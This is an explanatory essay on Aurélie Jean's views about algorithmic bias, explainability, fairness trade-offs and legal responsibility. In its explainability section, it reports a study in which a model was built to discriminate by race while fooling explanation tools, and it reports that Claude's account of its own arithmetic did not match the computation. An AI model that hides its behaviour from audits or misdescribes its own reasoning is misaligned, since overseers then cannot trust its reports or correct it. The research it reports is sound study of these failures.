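# Aurélie Jean on Thinkerview: algorithms, bias and the accountability of AI models

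## Who Aurélie Jean is and where she set out her views

Aurélie Jean is a French computational scientist, entrepreneur and author who explains algorithms to readers with no training in computing. An algorithm is a finite sequence of operations that turns inputs into a result. Long division done by hand is one, and so is the software that orders the posts on a social network. Jean has worked with algorithms in university laboratories, at the financial-data company Bloomberg and in her own firms. Two of her books, *De l'autre côté de la machine* ("On the other side of the machine", 2019) and *Les algorithmes font-ils la loi ?* (2021), set out her views on bias, the law and public fear of artificial intelligence. Her name is also linked to Thinkerview, a French web channel that publishes long interviews by a host who never appears on screen.

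### Career and commercial interests

Jean's grandparents raised her. In *Transcription OTW* (January 2026), BNP Paribas Personal Finance's transcript of an interview for the series *On The Way*, she says she first wanted to do research at seven, when a radio programme in their kitchen mentioned scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She studied physics and mechanics in Paris and then took a doctorate at the École des Mines de Paris, an engineering school. The school's page, Mines Paris – PSL's *Interview with Aurélie Jean* (2024), dates the doctorate to 2009 and names her supervisors as Dominique Jeulin and Samuel Forest.

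Her thesis was about rubber filled with nanoparticles of carbon black. According to *De l'autre côté de la machine* (2020), a reading note on her first book by the trade body Syntec Numérique, the aim was to predict how elastic the rubber would be from the conditions under which a manufacturer mixes it. Because particles that small are hard to study directly, Jean and her colleagues wrote an algorithm that modelled their shapes, and simulated the material on a computer.

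Jean moved to the United States during the financial crisis, when jobs were scarce, and found a post in medicine. *Aurélie Jean*, a profile from the expert network of Oxford's Saïd Business School, places her at Pennsylvania State University and MIT from 2009 to 2016. One project simulated laboratory-grown heart muscle, which might one day replace tissue destroyed by a heart attack. The simulations helped researchers understand how the tissue regenerates without running every test in the laboratory. Another project, on head injuries, aimed to estimate a person's risk from the kind of blow they had received. Jean describes the heart work as still basic research.

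In 2016 Jean joined Bloomberg in New York, where she worked for two years as a senior software developer, and launched In Silico Veritas, a consultancy on data, algorithms and simulation. Since 2020 she has worked on breast cancer. She says the disease has been developing for two to five years by the time a tumour shows on a mammogram, and her team is looking for faint signals in the image from that earlier period. A second product is meant to estimate a woman's cardiovascular risk from the same mammogram. The Saïd profile names the breast-cancer company as DPEEX, which she co-founded in 2021 and serves as chief AI officer. In the 2026 transcript, which garbles several names, she chairs and runs Infra, a start-up that works on preventive medicine for women. Neither source explains how the two names relate.

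Jean earns her living from algorithms. She builds them, advises companies on them, sits on boards, teaches executives and writes press columns. This work gives her first-hand knowledge of how people make a model and where they go wrong, but also a stake in how the public and the state receive the technology. In the 2026 interview she argues that France should rethink how it pays for medical AI so that patients everywhere have access to it, and she names cost as the main obstacle. Her own company hopes to supply radiology centres with this kind of product. She is open about the company, and her argument may well be right. But she also advises listeners to look into the motives of anyone who talks about AI, and this sound advice applies to her too.

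### Thinkerview

Thinkerview began in 2013. Its host, a former hacker living in Paris who goes by Sky, questions his guests from off camera while they sit on a plain grey chair. Conversations last about two hours on average, though the left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon stayed for nearly five. They often go out live and are archived with little or no editing. In *Searching for Sky*, a journalist's essay on the ethics of the host's anonymity, Vescera traces the channel's rise to the Yellow Vest protests of 2018, during which it grew from 200,000 subscribers to 310,000. By 2023 it had more than 1.1 million. The channel claims that audience donations are its only regular income, though it also once received a €50,000 public grant.

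On its site, Thinkerview commits to testing ideas by finding their flaws and giving time to views that get little coverage elsewhere. Admirers think it does the second very well. François Boulo, a spokesman for the Yellow Vests, said on the channel that it went some way towards the democratisation of knowledge that the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had hoped for. *La redécouverte d'un ethos journalistique avec la chaîne YouTube Thinkerview* (2019), an academic discourse analysis, examines how the long interviews win a loyal audience and draw it into handling information critically.

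Critics find fault with how the channel tests ideas. Sky rarely cuts a guest off, and no one checks facts during the broadcast. Vescera cites Michel Collon, a Belgian essayist who claimed in a 2016 appearance that the CIA was training European followers of the Islamic State. Collon offered no proof, and Sky did not ask for any. Since 2018 the channel's website has let users flag doubtful statements, but people who watch on YouTube or listen to the podcast don't see this tool. However, one reviewer on Thinkerview's podcast page complained in 2019 that Sky interrupts his guests and lets his own opinions colour the questions. A single review is weak evidence against Vescera's account, but it does suggest that Sky's handling varies from guest to guest.

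This two-hour format gives a technical guest more time to define terms than a short television slot would, but overstatements may go unchallenged. Searches for Jean's own Thinkerview interview turn up no page, recording or transcript, and no title, date, length or list of questions. The record of her positions is therefore her books and her interviews with other outlets.

Those other interviews span almost a decade. The earliest, Numeum's *Aurélie Jean, expert interview* (2017), predates her first book and covers her training and research. FrancoFiles' *Aurélie Jean* (2023), a 36-minute podcast episode from the French embassy in Washington, covers subjects from ChatGPT and TikTok to cancer detection. The 2026 transcript is the most useful for the technical side of her thinking because in it she explains step by step what an AI model is.

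### The two books

The philosopher Gaspard Koenig suggested that Jean write *De l'autre côté de la machine*, which is part memoir and part lesson. She began it at 36 and published it at 37. In *La femme et la machine. Aurélie Jean au pays des algorithmes*, the literary scholar Mistreanu finds three interwoven family trees in the book. The first is Jean's own family, above all the grandfather who explained bicycle dynamos and the colour of the sky to her. The second is a line of scientific forebears that includes the physicist Richard Feynman and the programming pioneer Grace Hopper. The third is the line of computers descended from the Mark I, the wartime calculator that Jean went to see at Harvard in 2011.

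The title plays on Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. For Jean, the mirror is the computer. A scientist passes through it into a simulated world, learns something about rubber or heart muscle, and brings that knowledge back to the real world. Jean takes the reader on the same trip, using episodes from her career to teach her lessons. She admits, for instance, that she once thought the word "algorithm" was Greek. It comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century Persian mathematician.

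All this is meant to demystify algorithms. Jean argues that an algorithm has no consciousness or will, and that whether it does good or harm depends on the people who design and use it. She blames the public's confusion partly on science fiction and partly on vocabulary. Scientists and journalists say that algorithms "learn", "decide" or "listen to us", and she calls such words false friends because they lead people to treat a program as a being that could bear responsibility. The book also includes a long discussion of algorithmic bias, which she traces to the people behind the program. It covers Chinese state surveillance, dating apps and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a consultancy exploited the data of some 90 million Facebook users for political ends.

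Mistreanu is a sympathetic reader but finds two historical errors. Jean credits five women with programming ENIAC, an early American computer, when there were six, and she dates the first computer "bug", an actual insect, to 1945 instead of 1947. Neither error affects the argument. More importantly, Mistreanu suspects that Jean exaggerates her own early mistakes, as autobiographers do, to make better lessons of them. That is a reason to read the anecdotes as teaching material and to look elsewhere for evidence about how algorithms behave.

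*Les algorithmes font-ils la loi ?*, published in October 2021, has a narrower subject. *Faire la loi* means to make the law and, in everyday French, to boss people about. English versions of the title keep only the everyday sense. The Agility Effect's *Algorithms are neither good nor bad, they're what we make them* uses "Are algorithms calling the shots?", and Preligens (2021), a company blog that put three questions to her, uses "Do algorithms rule?" Jean means both senses, and she asks how a society should write its laws, and how its courts and officials should apply them, once algorithms are involved in so much of what those laws govern.

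Her answer follows from the first book. If algorithms are what people make of them, people can set the terms on which they operate. In an interview for the weekly *La Vie*, de Maupeou (2021) introduces her as a supporter of rules for the "algorithmic jungle". Jean does not think law always arrives too late. Her example on the Preligens blog is the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation, which in her view changed how other countries think about collecting personal data, starting with the United States and California's privacy act. In the same answers, she calls for teaching about the subject from kindergarten onwards. She had already proposed education as the remedy in 2019, and by 2021 she had added regulation.

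Since her first book, she has written *L'apprentissage fait la force* (2020), which continues that book's educational theme, and *Le code a changé*, about love and sexuality in the age of algorithms. She has also written an introduction, *Les Algorithmes*, for the pocket series Que sais-je?

### Rules that people write and rules that come from data

Much of what Jean argues depends on which sort of algorithm she means, and a bank loan can illustrate the difference. Suppose a lending committee writes a single rule that grants a loan if the monthly repayment is no more than a third of the applicant's monthly income. This is an explicit algorithm, meaning that people wrote its rules down and anyone can read each step. An applicant who earns €3,000 a month and would repay €1,050 is refused, and can see from the rule that the reason is a repayment ratio of 35%, which is above the limit.

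Now suppose that the bank drops the rule and collects the records of 50,000 past loans. Each record holds the borrower's repayment ratio, the number of payments they had missed before, their years in the same job, and whether they paid the loan back. These records are the training data, the examples that fix the model's internal numbers. The bank's analysts choose a formula and leave four numbers in it blank:

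score = *a* + *b* × (repayment ratio) + *c* × (missed payments) + *d* × (years in job)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The second line only converts the score, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer starts with arbitrary values for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and compares the probabilities they produce with what the 50,000 borrowers did. It then shifts each value slightly in the direction that reduces the total error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. The result is called a learned model because its rules come from fitting to data rather than being written by a person.

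Suppose the fitting gives *a* = −3, *b* = 4, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = −0.1, and the bank refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 12%. The applicant with the 35% ratio has missed no payments and has spent six years in the same job. Their score is −2.2 and their probability of default is about 10%, so this time the bank grants the loan. A second applicant has a ratio of only 30%, which the committee would have accepted, but has missed one payment and spent only a year in the job. Their score is −1.1 and their probability is about 25%, so the bank refuses. One missed payment counts as much as twenty percentage points of repayment ratio because of the repayment records, not because anyone at the bank chose that weighting. People did choose the records, the formula, the measure of error and the 12% limit.

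French researchers, including Bertail, Bounie and colleagues (2019) in *Algorithmes*, a report on bias and fairness, call this second sort a "statistical learning algorithm". Jean's description in the 2026 interview matches the phrase closely. She says that an AI model is purely statistical, with parameter values calculated from a training set, and that a large language model may have several thousand billion parameters. Her example is a program that recognises sadness in photographs. After training on millions of pictures of people who are sad or not sad, it can label a new face correctly without understanding what sadness is. She does not contrast this with hand-written rules in the interview, but she has worked on both kinds of algorithm. She and her colleagues devised the algorithm for the carbon particles themselves, whereas the mammogram models, on her own definition of AI, get their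 parameters from data.

This distinction complicates a claim in Jean's first book. She wrote in 2019 that an algorithm, however sophisticated, only ever does what people programmed it to do, and she extended this to AI that learns. That is exactly true of the committee's rule. For the fitted model, it is true of the training procedure, which engineers wrote line by line, but nobody programmed the weight on missed payments, and the bank might not expect its value. Someone can at least inspect a model with four numbers, but reading thousands of billions of them one by one would explain very little. Her 2026 account is more accurate. The 2019 claim holds up better as a point about responsibility than as a technical description, since people at the bank made every choice that shaped the loan model, from the records to the limit.

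## How bias enters an algorithm

In Jean's account, people pass their biases on to what they build. In ESCP's *Investigating algorithmic bias in tech with Aurélie Jean & Amélia Matar* (2021), a podcast page from the French business school, she says that gender, social background, language and religion all shape how we see other people, and that "we tend to transfer those biases to algorithms". The page's examples are sexist hiring software and facial recognition that makes racist errors. Speaking to de Maupeou, Jean added lending tools that disadvantage women and a Facebook failure of September 2021, in which an automatic prompt asked users who had watched videos of Black people whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates".

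Jean does not think a developer can eliminate bias. Her first book treats it as a trap that is hard to avoid and, as Mistreanu notes, ends with Jean still looking for bias in her own work. In Syntec Numérique's more optimistic account of her view, biases are inevitable but are the best thing that could happen to a scientist who can recognise them.

### Statistical bias, cognitive bias and discrimination

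The word "bias" has several meanings. In statistics, it means an error that tends in one direction. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy every morning is biased, while one that is off by two kilos in either direction at random is only imprecise. Cognitive bias is a slant in someone's judgement, such as a recruiter's preference for candidates who resemble them. Saporta (2022), in *Équité, explicabilité, paradoxes et biais*, adds societal bias to these two, and Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, examines how statistical bias can come to matter morally.

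Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, describes the two forms of unlawful discrimination that American law recognises. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race or gender. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a historically disadvantaged group.

Any of these can occur without the others. A model that always predicts too little rain is statistically biased but doesn't discriminate against anyone. A model that predicts with perfect accuracy which applicants will take parental leave has no statistical bias, yet an employer who used it to reject those applicants could be breaking the law. Discrimination can also be deliberate rather than the result of unconscious bias. Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026) covers a start-up in Alsace whose former employees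 accuse it of building recruitment software to exclude women, older people and people of African origin. The company disputes this. If the accusation is true, someone ordered the discrimination, and a lesson on cognitive bias would not have prevented it.

### From the choice of problem to daily use

In her interview with BNP Paribas Personal Finance, Jean gives an example from medicine. She says that doctors long studied heart attack symptoms in men and assumed that women's were the same. According to her, men tend to feel pain in the chest and left arm, whereas women tend to have jaw pain and nausea, and doctors recognised this difference only about ten years ago. She has no doubt that many women's heart attacks went unrecognised as a result. Her contrast is too sharp, however, since chest pain is common in women too.

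That story involves no algorithm, but if a hospital now trained a model on its old emergency records to predict which patients are having a heart attack, the old mistake could enter the model in several ways. OECS, an MIT Press encyclopedia, lists the stages at which bias can arise, from the first idea through problem framing and data preparation to deployment.

Someone has to decide which illnesses to build models for. Jean points out that endometriosis has always existed but has only recently attracted serious investment. Her company began with breast cancer because one of her partners specialised in mammography and Jean had just lost her grandmother to the disease.

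The next step is to choose the target. The hospital wants to know who needs urgent treatment, but the model has to predict something in the records, which is a past diagnosis. Having been diagnosed with a heart attack therefore stands in for having had one. *Mixité et intelligence artificielle* (2019), an article from the French human-rights league (LDH), describes this translation of a goal into a target as a subjective step.

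The data may also leave out relevant information. If the admission form had a box for arm pain but none for jaw pain, no formula can use jaw pain. The people in the data can be unrepresentative too. LDH gives the example of a face-recognition system trained on faces that are 90% male. In Université Laval's *Trois questions sur les biais de genre liés à l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), the management professor Gaëlle Falcon notes that about 80% of Wikipedia profiles are of men, so a model trained on them will tend to associate being remarkable with being male.

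The labels are the answers attached to the training examples, and in this case they introduce the most bias. If a doctor sent a woman home twenty years ago with nausea and an aching jaw, she appears in the records as "no heart attack". Training treats that label as correct and adjusts the model to reproduce it. Bertail and colleagues warn that machine learning sometimes amplifies the bias in historical data rather than just copying it.

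Then the designers choose which inputs the model uses and what score triggers an alert to a nurse. Jean's claim fits this stage best, because a developer's assumptions directly shape the product. For example, a man who has only heard of chest pain may see no reason to include other symptoms.

Testing may not catch the problem. Engineers usually hold back some of the records and compare the model's predictions with them. Those records contain the same wrong labels, so a model that would send the same women home matches them and scores well.

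Once the hospital uses the model, a patient with a low score may get no further examination, so nobody records her heart attack. The next version of the model then trains on data that omits it. Jean describes a similar loop on Instagram. The recommendation algorithm promotes popular posts, which makes them more popular. Faces attract more likes than landscapes, so people post more pictures of themselves, and the algorithm promotes those too.

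The hospital model can fail women even if nobody is prejudiced against them, so a reader who looks for a prejudiced programmer will miss the cause. Jean's claim is true of the whole chain only if "human biases" includes what a profession neglected to study decades ago.

### What a test can miss

Even when every label is right, a single accuracy score can hide a large difference between groups. If a model is right for 97% of the 900 people in one group and 77% of the 100 people in another, it is right for 950 of the 1,000 people, and the developer can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95%. But the error rate is 3% in the large group and 23% in the small one, which has a tenth of the people and 23 of the 50 errors.

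Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it reduces the total error, and a one-point improvement prevents nine mistakes in the large group but only one in the small group. Reporting results separately for each group reveals the gap, provided the testers thought of the right groups and know who belongs to them.

Chatbots are harder to test because many requests have no single correct answer. One method is to send the same request repeatedly and change only one word. Imperatrice (2026) tried this with several models and several origins in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, an August 2026 article for the French technology site Numerama. Users had noticed that Google's Gemini and its AI search mode could react very differently to the same request depending on the nationality in it, and that telling Google "I am with an Algerian" could set off an alarmed reply. Because only the nationality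 changes, nothing else can explain a consistent difference. A newsroom test like this is evidence that the bias exists, but measuring its size would take many runs of each version and a count of the alarmed replies for each nationality, because a chatbot's answers also vary from one run to the next.

### When two fair measures conflict

A careful team could find and repair a fault such as a missing box on a form, but bias can't be repaired this way when two reasonable standards of fairness conflict for the same model.

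A hypothetical model predicts who has a certain trait in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people have the trait, a base rate of 50%, and in group B, 200 do, a base rate of 20%. In each group, the model finds 80% of the people with the trait, and 80% of the people it flags have it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
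| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People without the trait | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but the false positive rate, the share of people without the trait who are wrongly flagged, differs. It is 100 out of 500 in group A and 40 out of 800 in group B, so a person without the trait is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

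No error in the model causes this. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the share of people with the trait whom the model finds, and *v* the share of flags that are correct, then

false positive rate = *r* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *r* and *v* both at 0.8, the first two factors multiply to 0.2 in both groups. The last factor is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. Whenever *p* differs between the groups, equal values of *r* and *v* produce unequal false positive rates.

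If an operator requires a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, the model can wrongly flag only 25 people in group A. For 80% of its flags there to be correct, it can flag only 125 people, 100 correctly and 25 wrongly, so it finds 20% of those with the trait instead of 80%. If it still found 400 of them, 94% of its flags would be correct in group A and 80% in group B, so the same flag would mean different things in each group. The conflict disappears only if the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal, and Green calls both cases exceedingly rare.

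COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and American judges see the result when they decide whether to release someone before trial. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and called it biased against Black people. Among defendants whom the police did not arrest again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have received a "high risk" label.

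Northpointe and some academics replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. They argued that a "high risk" label should mean a similar probability of reoffending for each race, and with COMPAS it did. Researchers call this standard "sufficiency" and ProPublica's standard, equal rates of false positives and false negatives across races, "separation". Both sides' figures were correct. Computer scientists soon proved that no imperfect model can meet both standards when base rates differ, as they did in the Florida data.

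The proof also leaves aside how the base rates are measured. In this dispute they are rates of re-arrest, and *Algorithmic “fairness”*, an online text that works through the case, notes that the higher figure for Black defendants may itself reflect policing and resources. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, they will make more arrests there for the same conduct. A "high risk" rating could then be equally accurate about future arrests in both groups and still misjudge who will commit a crime. As in the hospital, the fault would lie in the labels, and choosing between sufficiency and separation would not correct it.

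### Green's objection and Jean's remedies

In his 2026 book *Algorithmic Realism*, Ben Green, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, criticizes what he calls algorithmic formalism, the habit of judging an algorithm by its mathematical properties and ignoring the institution around it. In the slides for a talk on the same material, he replaces the question "Is this algorithm fair?" with the question of whether the algorithm reduces social and material inequality.

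Green's work in Boston illustrates his point, as Guillaud (2026) recounts in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, a review of the book. The city's emergency service wanted faster response times. Green found that much of the demand came from people who needed social services more than urgent medical care, in a few neighbourhoods and mostly from late afternoon into the evening. Instead of redistributing ambulances, the obvious task for a data scientist, he and the service proposed a dedicated community team. It gave those people better care and freed ambulances for emergencies.

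The 2022 article's strategy, applied to defendants awaiting trial, is to reduce both the social disparities that produce unequal base rates and the harm that follows from a bad score. Green says that this escapes the impossibility result. The arithmetic still holds, but it can matter less, since a false positive rate of 20% is grave if a flag means jail and much less so if it means an offer of help. The strategy's weakness is that reform takes time. A judge who has to release or detain someone tonight cannot wait for fairer policing, and until it arrives somebody has to choose which kind of error to equalise.

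Jean offers three remedies for different parts of this problem. She wants developers to test algorithms before use, as drug companies test medicines, though she warns that drug trials traditionally enrolled only men. Testing by group would expose the model that fails 23% of a minority. It would also have revealed the gap in COMPAS, but would not have settled whether to close it. Checking the training data first, which she recommended to Preligens, might reveal the missing symptoms. Hubert Guillaud, who reviewed Green's book, has a wider worry about relying on tests. In *Auditer l'IA* (2026), he writes that auditing has become the main lever of AI regulation everywhere and may become the only one, losing its force as it spreads.

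Her second remedy is diverse teams, or technology built "for everyone, by everyone". According to ESCP, women make up one in five science graduates in Europe and 24% of employees in the technology sector worldwide. A mixed team should help most at the start, when people choose the problem and decide what to record. It can do less about labels that others wrote years ago, and it cannot resolve the conflict between fairness measures.

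Education is the third, including ethics courses for scientists. Jean took hers at 27, which she considers late. She has since refused to use animal-test data from a research group she knew worked without an ethical framework, and turned down a project involving almost personal customer data. Such refusals partly answer Green's objection, because they happen before there is a model to correct. But they depend on one person's conscience, and a client can hire someone else.

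Jean's views are closest to Green's when she discusses particular uses. She told de Maupeou that predicting future criminals with an algorithm is dangerous, partly because of bias and partly because a judge cannot in practice confirm or reject its suggestions. She is therefore objecting to any use of a tool like COMPAS in court, whatever its error rates. She was more favourable to DataJust, a French programme for estimating compensation for bodily injury, which aimed to reduce differences between regions and left the final decision to the judge.

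## Explaining an algorithm's decision and answering for it

Jean wants developers to be able to explain how their algorithms work, but she does not think they can always do so fully. In 2021, de Maupeou asked her whether society should give up algorithms that nobody can explain. Jean replied that a learned model, unlike an explicit algorithm, is "not fully explainable", because training defines its logic implicitly. She would still keep such models, since some detect brain tumours, but she wants developers to extract their logic step by step.

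She was more specific in her answers to Preligens, where she said developers should have to use methods for calculating explainability. They can apply these methods to the data before training, to the model during training, or to the finished model. They should aim for as much control as possible over the model's logic, "even partial", so that they can anticipate errors and discrimination. This demand is modest, and "as much as possible" weakens it by letting developers decide when they have done enough.

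*AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation*, a Cardiff University blog post, is stricter. It questions whether complex decisions really defy explanation, but argues that if they do, such algorithms "are not to be used at all" where the stakes are high. Jean's tumour example challenges this view, because a patient may well prefer an unexplained detection to none. The case for requiring an explanation is strongest, however, where nobody can check the result by other means. A biopsy can confirm a tumour, but someone refused a loan has no comparable way to show that the model was wrong.

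### One result, general behaviour and published code

A refused applicant wants to know why their application failed, while a regulator is more likely to ask how the model treats applicants in general, for instance how much a missed payment usually reduces their chances. In *Qualité, équité, transparence, vérification et explicabilité des décisions algorithmiques*, the computer scientist Abiteboul (2021) makes this distinction and gives a medical example. A doctor who gets only the answer "appendicitis" from a computer cannot justify the diagnosis to the patient or decide which further tests to order. He writes that for general diagnosis, doctors therefore prefer rule-based systems that give reasons, although they accept learned models for finding tumours.

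Publishing the code may answer neither question. The loan model's code is a few lines that add up four terms, and without the fitted values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, you can't tell from it whom the bank will refuse. In *Quelle transparence pour les algorithmes d’apprentissage machine ?*, Pégny and Ibnouhsein distinguish a descriptive sense of "transparency", which covers whether a program is intelligible, from a prescriptive one. A law can order a company to disclose its program without making the program intelligible.

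Disclosure is still useful. When the French state published the code of Parcoursup, the software that matches school-leavers to university places, people could study its rules and contest them. But the published code did not include the separate tools some universities used to rank applicants. In 2020 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, held that universities must publish their criteria after each admissions round.

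Abiteboul's second example is an encryption flaw in Debian, a free operating system. Anyone could read the code, yet two years passed before someone looked closely enough to find the error. He concludes that transparency makes checking easier but does not replace it. Researchers can also check a program by its effects. Some used a tool called AdFisher to create internet profiles that differed only in gender, and found that Google showed the male profiles advertisements for better-paid jobs much more often than the female ones.

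### Dividing a score between its causes

In a talk on regulation, the machine-learning researcher Guedj (2025) points out that "explainability" covers several techniques. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result. Counterfactuals describe a change in the inputs that would have produced a different result. Feature attributions assign each input a share of the result.

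The best-known attribution method uses Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's joint gain among its members, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine-learning models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Suppose a loan model gives a score of 40 with no information about the applicant, 60 with only the income, 50 with only the postcode, and 80 with both. The method divides the 40-point increase from the first score to the last between income and postcode.

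How much income adds depends on whether it comes first or second, so the method tries both orders and takes the average.

| Order | Added by income | Added by postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Postcode first | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The two contributions add up to exactly 40. On their own, income adds 20 points and postcode 10, so 10 of the 40 points appear only when the model has both. The method gives half of these to each. With more inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

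φ(*i*) = average over all orders of [score with *i* and the inputs before it − score with only the inputs before it]

Twenty inputs already produce more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the average from a sample.

The phrase "only the income" is ambiguous, because the model also needs a postcode to run and the analyst has to fill one in. She can draw it from all applicants or only from those with a similar income. If well-paid people cluster in certain postcodes, the two methods give different scores and therefore different contributions, so two honest analysts can explain the same decision by the same model differently.

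Even correct Shapley values only describe the model. They can show the applicant that her postcode raised her score by 15 points, but not whether a bank ought to use postcodes, whether hers stands in for ethnic origin, or whether her neighbours really do repay more often. A bank with an unlawful rule could publish an accurate attribution of it. A dishonest developer could also hide discrimination from the explanation software. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial ones that such software generates, and the explanations often pointed to harmless inputs instead of race.

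### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by building models that people can read from the start. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues that an explanation produced afterwards is a second, simpler model of the original. The explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. The person affected by a decision cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

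Rudin also rejects the assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate than a black box. For records with meaningful entries, such as criminal histories or loan files, she finds the difference in accuracy is often negligible. Her main example is a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which predicted re-arrest in the Florida data about as accurately as COMPAS. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well.

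This adds a third option to the two Jean discussed with de Maupeou, keeping an opaque model or doing without it. A bank could replace an opaque model with a readable one and probably lose little accuracy. Mammograms are harder because a single pixel means nothing. Even so, in 2021 Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues built a model that assesses a breast lesion by comparing parts of it with earlier cases, and it was as accurate as less readable models. It relied on features radiologists already recognise, such as the edge of a lump. Jean's company is looking for earlier signs, so her defence of partly explained models is more persuasive for her own product than for tumour detection in general.

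Large language models can't be replaced with readable models of similar ability, and explanations of them are still partial in 2026. The law firm Michalsons credits the AI company Anthropic's work on circuit tracing with helping businesses meet legal demands for transparency. In circuit tracing, researchers replace parts of a model with more readable substitutes and follow the steps that lead to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked their model Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and traced an intermediate step, "Texas", before "Austin". But they got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

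A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match what it computed. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. But the trace showed one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit.

### Who answers for a harmful decision

Jean's argument about responsibility starts from the claim that an algorithm has no consciousness and cannot take responsibility, which Mistreanu quotes from Jean's first book. The published summary of Jean's *Les algorithmes font-ils la loi ?* (2021) adds that algorithms have no legal personality before a court.

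An algorithm's lack of consciousness does not rule out legal personality. A limited company has no consciousness either, yet it can own property and be sued. Legislators could do the same for software, and in 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. The EU never adopted the idea. Leaving it alone makes practical sense because a company can pay damages out of its assets, but a loan model owns nothing, and giving it legal personality would mainly protect its owners.

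Jean's next premise is that there are people behind every algorithm. In the BNP Paribas Personal Finance transcript, she says that some people design AI models, others own them and others use them. She adds that the user is responsible too, because someone can misuse a well-designed tool. She concludes that people must answer for the results.

The argument still has a gap, because the fact that people took part does not show that any of them was at fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, and that blaming them would then be unjust. One answer is to separate blame from accountability. Someone who profits from running something unpredictable can owe compensation for the harm it does, even if they took every reasonable care. Jean's conclusion follows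 once this principle is added.

It is harder to say which people should answer. Suppose a company trains an emergency-room model on the hospital records described earlier, in which doctors had missed many women's heart attacks, and tests only its overall accuracy. A hospital buys the model and, because nurses complain of too many alarms, raises the score needed to trigger an alert. It also gives its doctors a few minutes per patient. One doctor sees a woman with nausea and an aching jaw, notes her low score and sends her home, where she has a heart attack. Suppose also that better data, the original alert level or a second look would each have prevented this.

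All three parties contributed, and each can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others. Jean's principle usefully rules out the excuse that the algorithm decided, but it does not divide the responsibility. One reasonable way to divide it is by what each party could have known and changed. Only the company could examine the training records and report the model's results for women separately. The hospital chose the alert level and the workload. The doctor could have asked more questions but could not inspect the model.

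Jean objects to predicting crime because a judge cannot in practice check the result. The same reasoning supports leniency towards a hurried doctor. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name, because the human nearest to the failure takes the blame for a system they barely control. Jean's defence of DataJust, the compensation programme, therefore cannot rest only on the judge making the final decision. The judge must also be able to check the programme's suggestion, which is at least easier for a sum of money than for a prediction of crime, since the sum can be compared with earlier awards.

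Explanations matter here as evidence. Unless the company has recorded its results by sex, the patient's lawyer will struggle to show that the model was at fault. A company that cannot explain its decisions may also lose its customers' trust. In *Opening the Black Box*, Martens describes the Apple Card affair, in which a man received a much higher credit limit than his wife despite their shared assets, and observes that many consumers no longer accept a black box as an excuse. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination, but by then the poor explanations had damaged customers' trust.

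### Regulating the practices around an algorithm

Jean told Preligens that "you can't regulate an algorithm" because "you often can't fully evaluate it". She would instead regulate how people develop, test and use it. The summary of her 2021 book similarly calls for taming algorithms instead of regulating them, through flexible, forward-looking laws.

Her reason is not very convincing. Regulators approve medicines based on trials even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work, and medicines are her own model for testing algorithms. She gives de Maupeou a better reason when she says that the same technique can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Facial recognition in the street risks mass surveillance, while at a border it only matches travellers to their biometric passports. She therefore warns against bans on principle.

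Jean does not expect companies to restrain themselves. She says people once hoped that firms with an ethical stance would win customers, but this did not happen, because the market has a few very large players for whom the economic risk is too great. Some of these players now ask states for rules, and she believes they are sincere. She argues similarly about the "bubbles" in which social networks show people only what their category already likes. Engineers know how to avoid them, but the business model relies on them, so she wants the rule to apply to the business model. She opposes slowing innovation down to let the law catch up, and thinks testing would save developers the time they now spend dealing with scandals.

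### What the law requires in December 2026

In 2021 Jean complained that no rule required developers to carry out explainability calculations, though France already had rules on explanations. A 2016 law gives people rights to information about the algorithms behind administrative decisions. On 12 June 2018 the Constitutional Council accepted that an authority may decide an individual case by algorithm alone, but only if it controls the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

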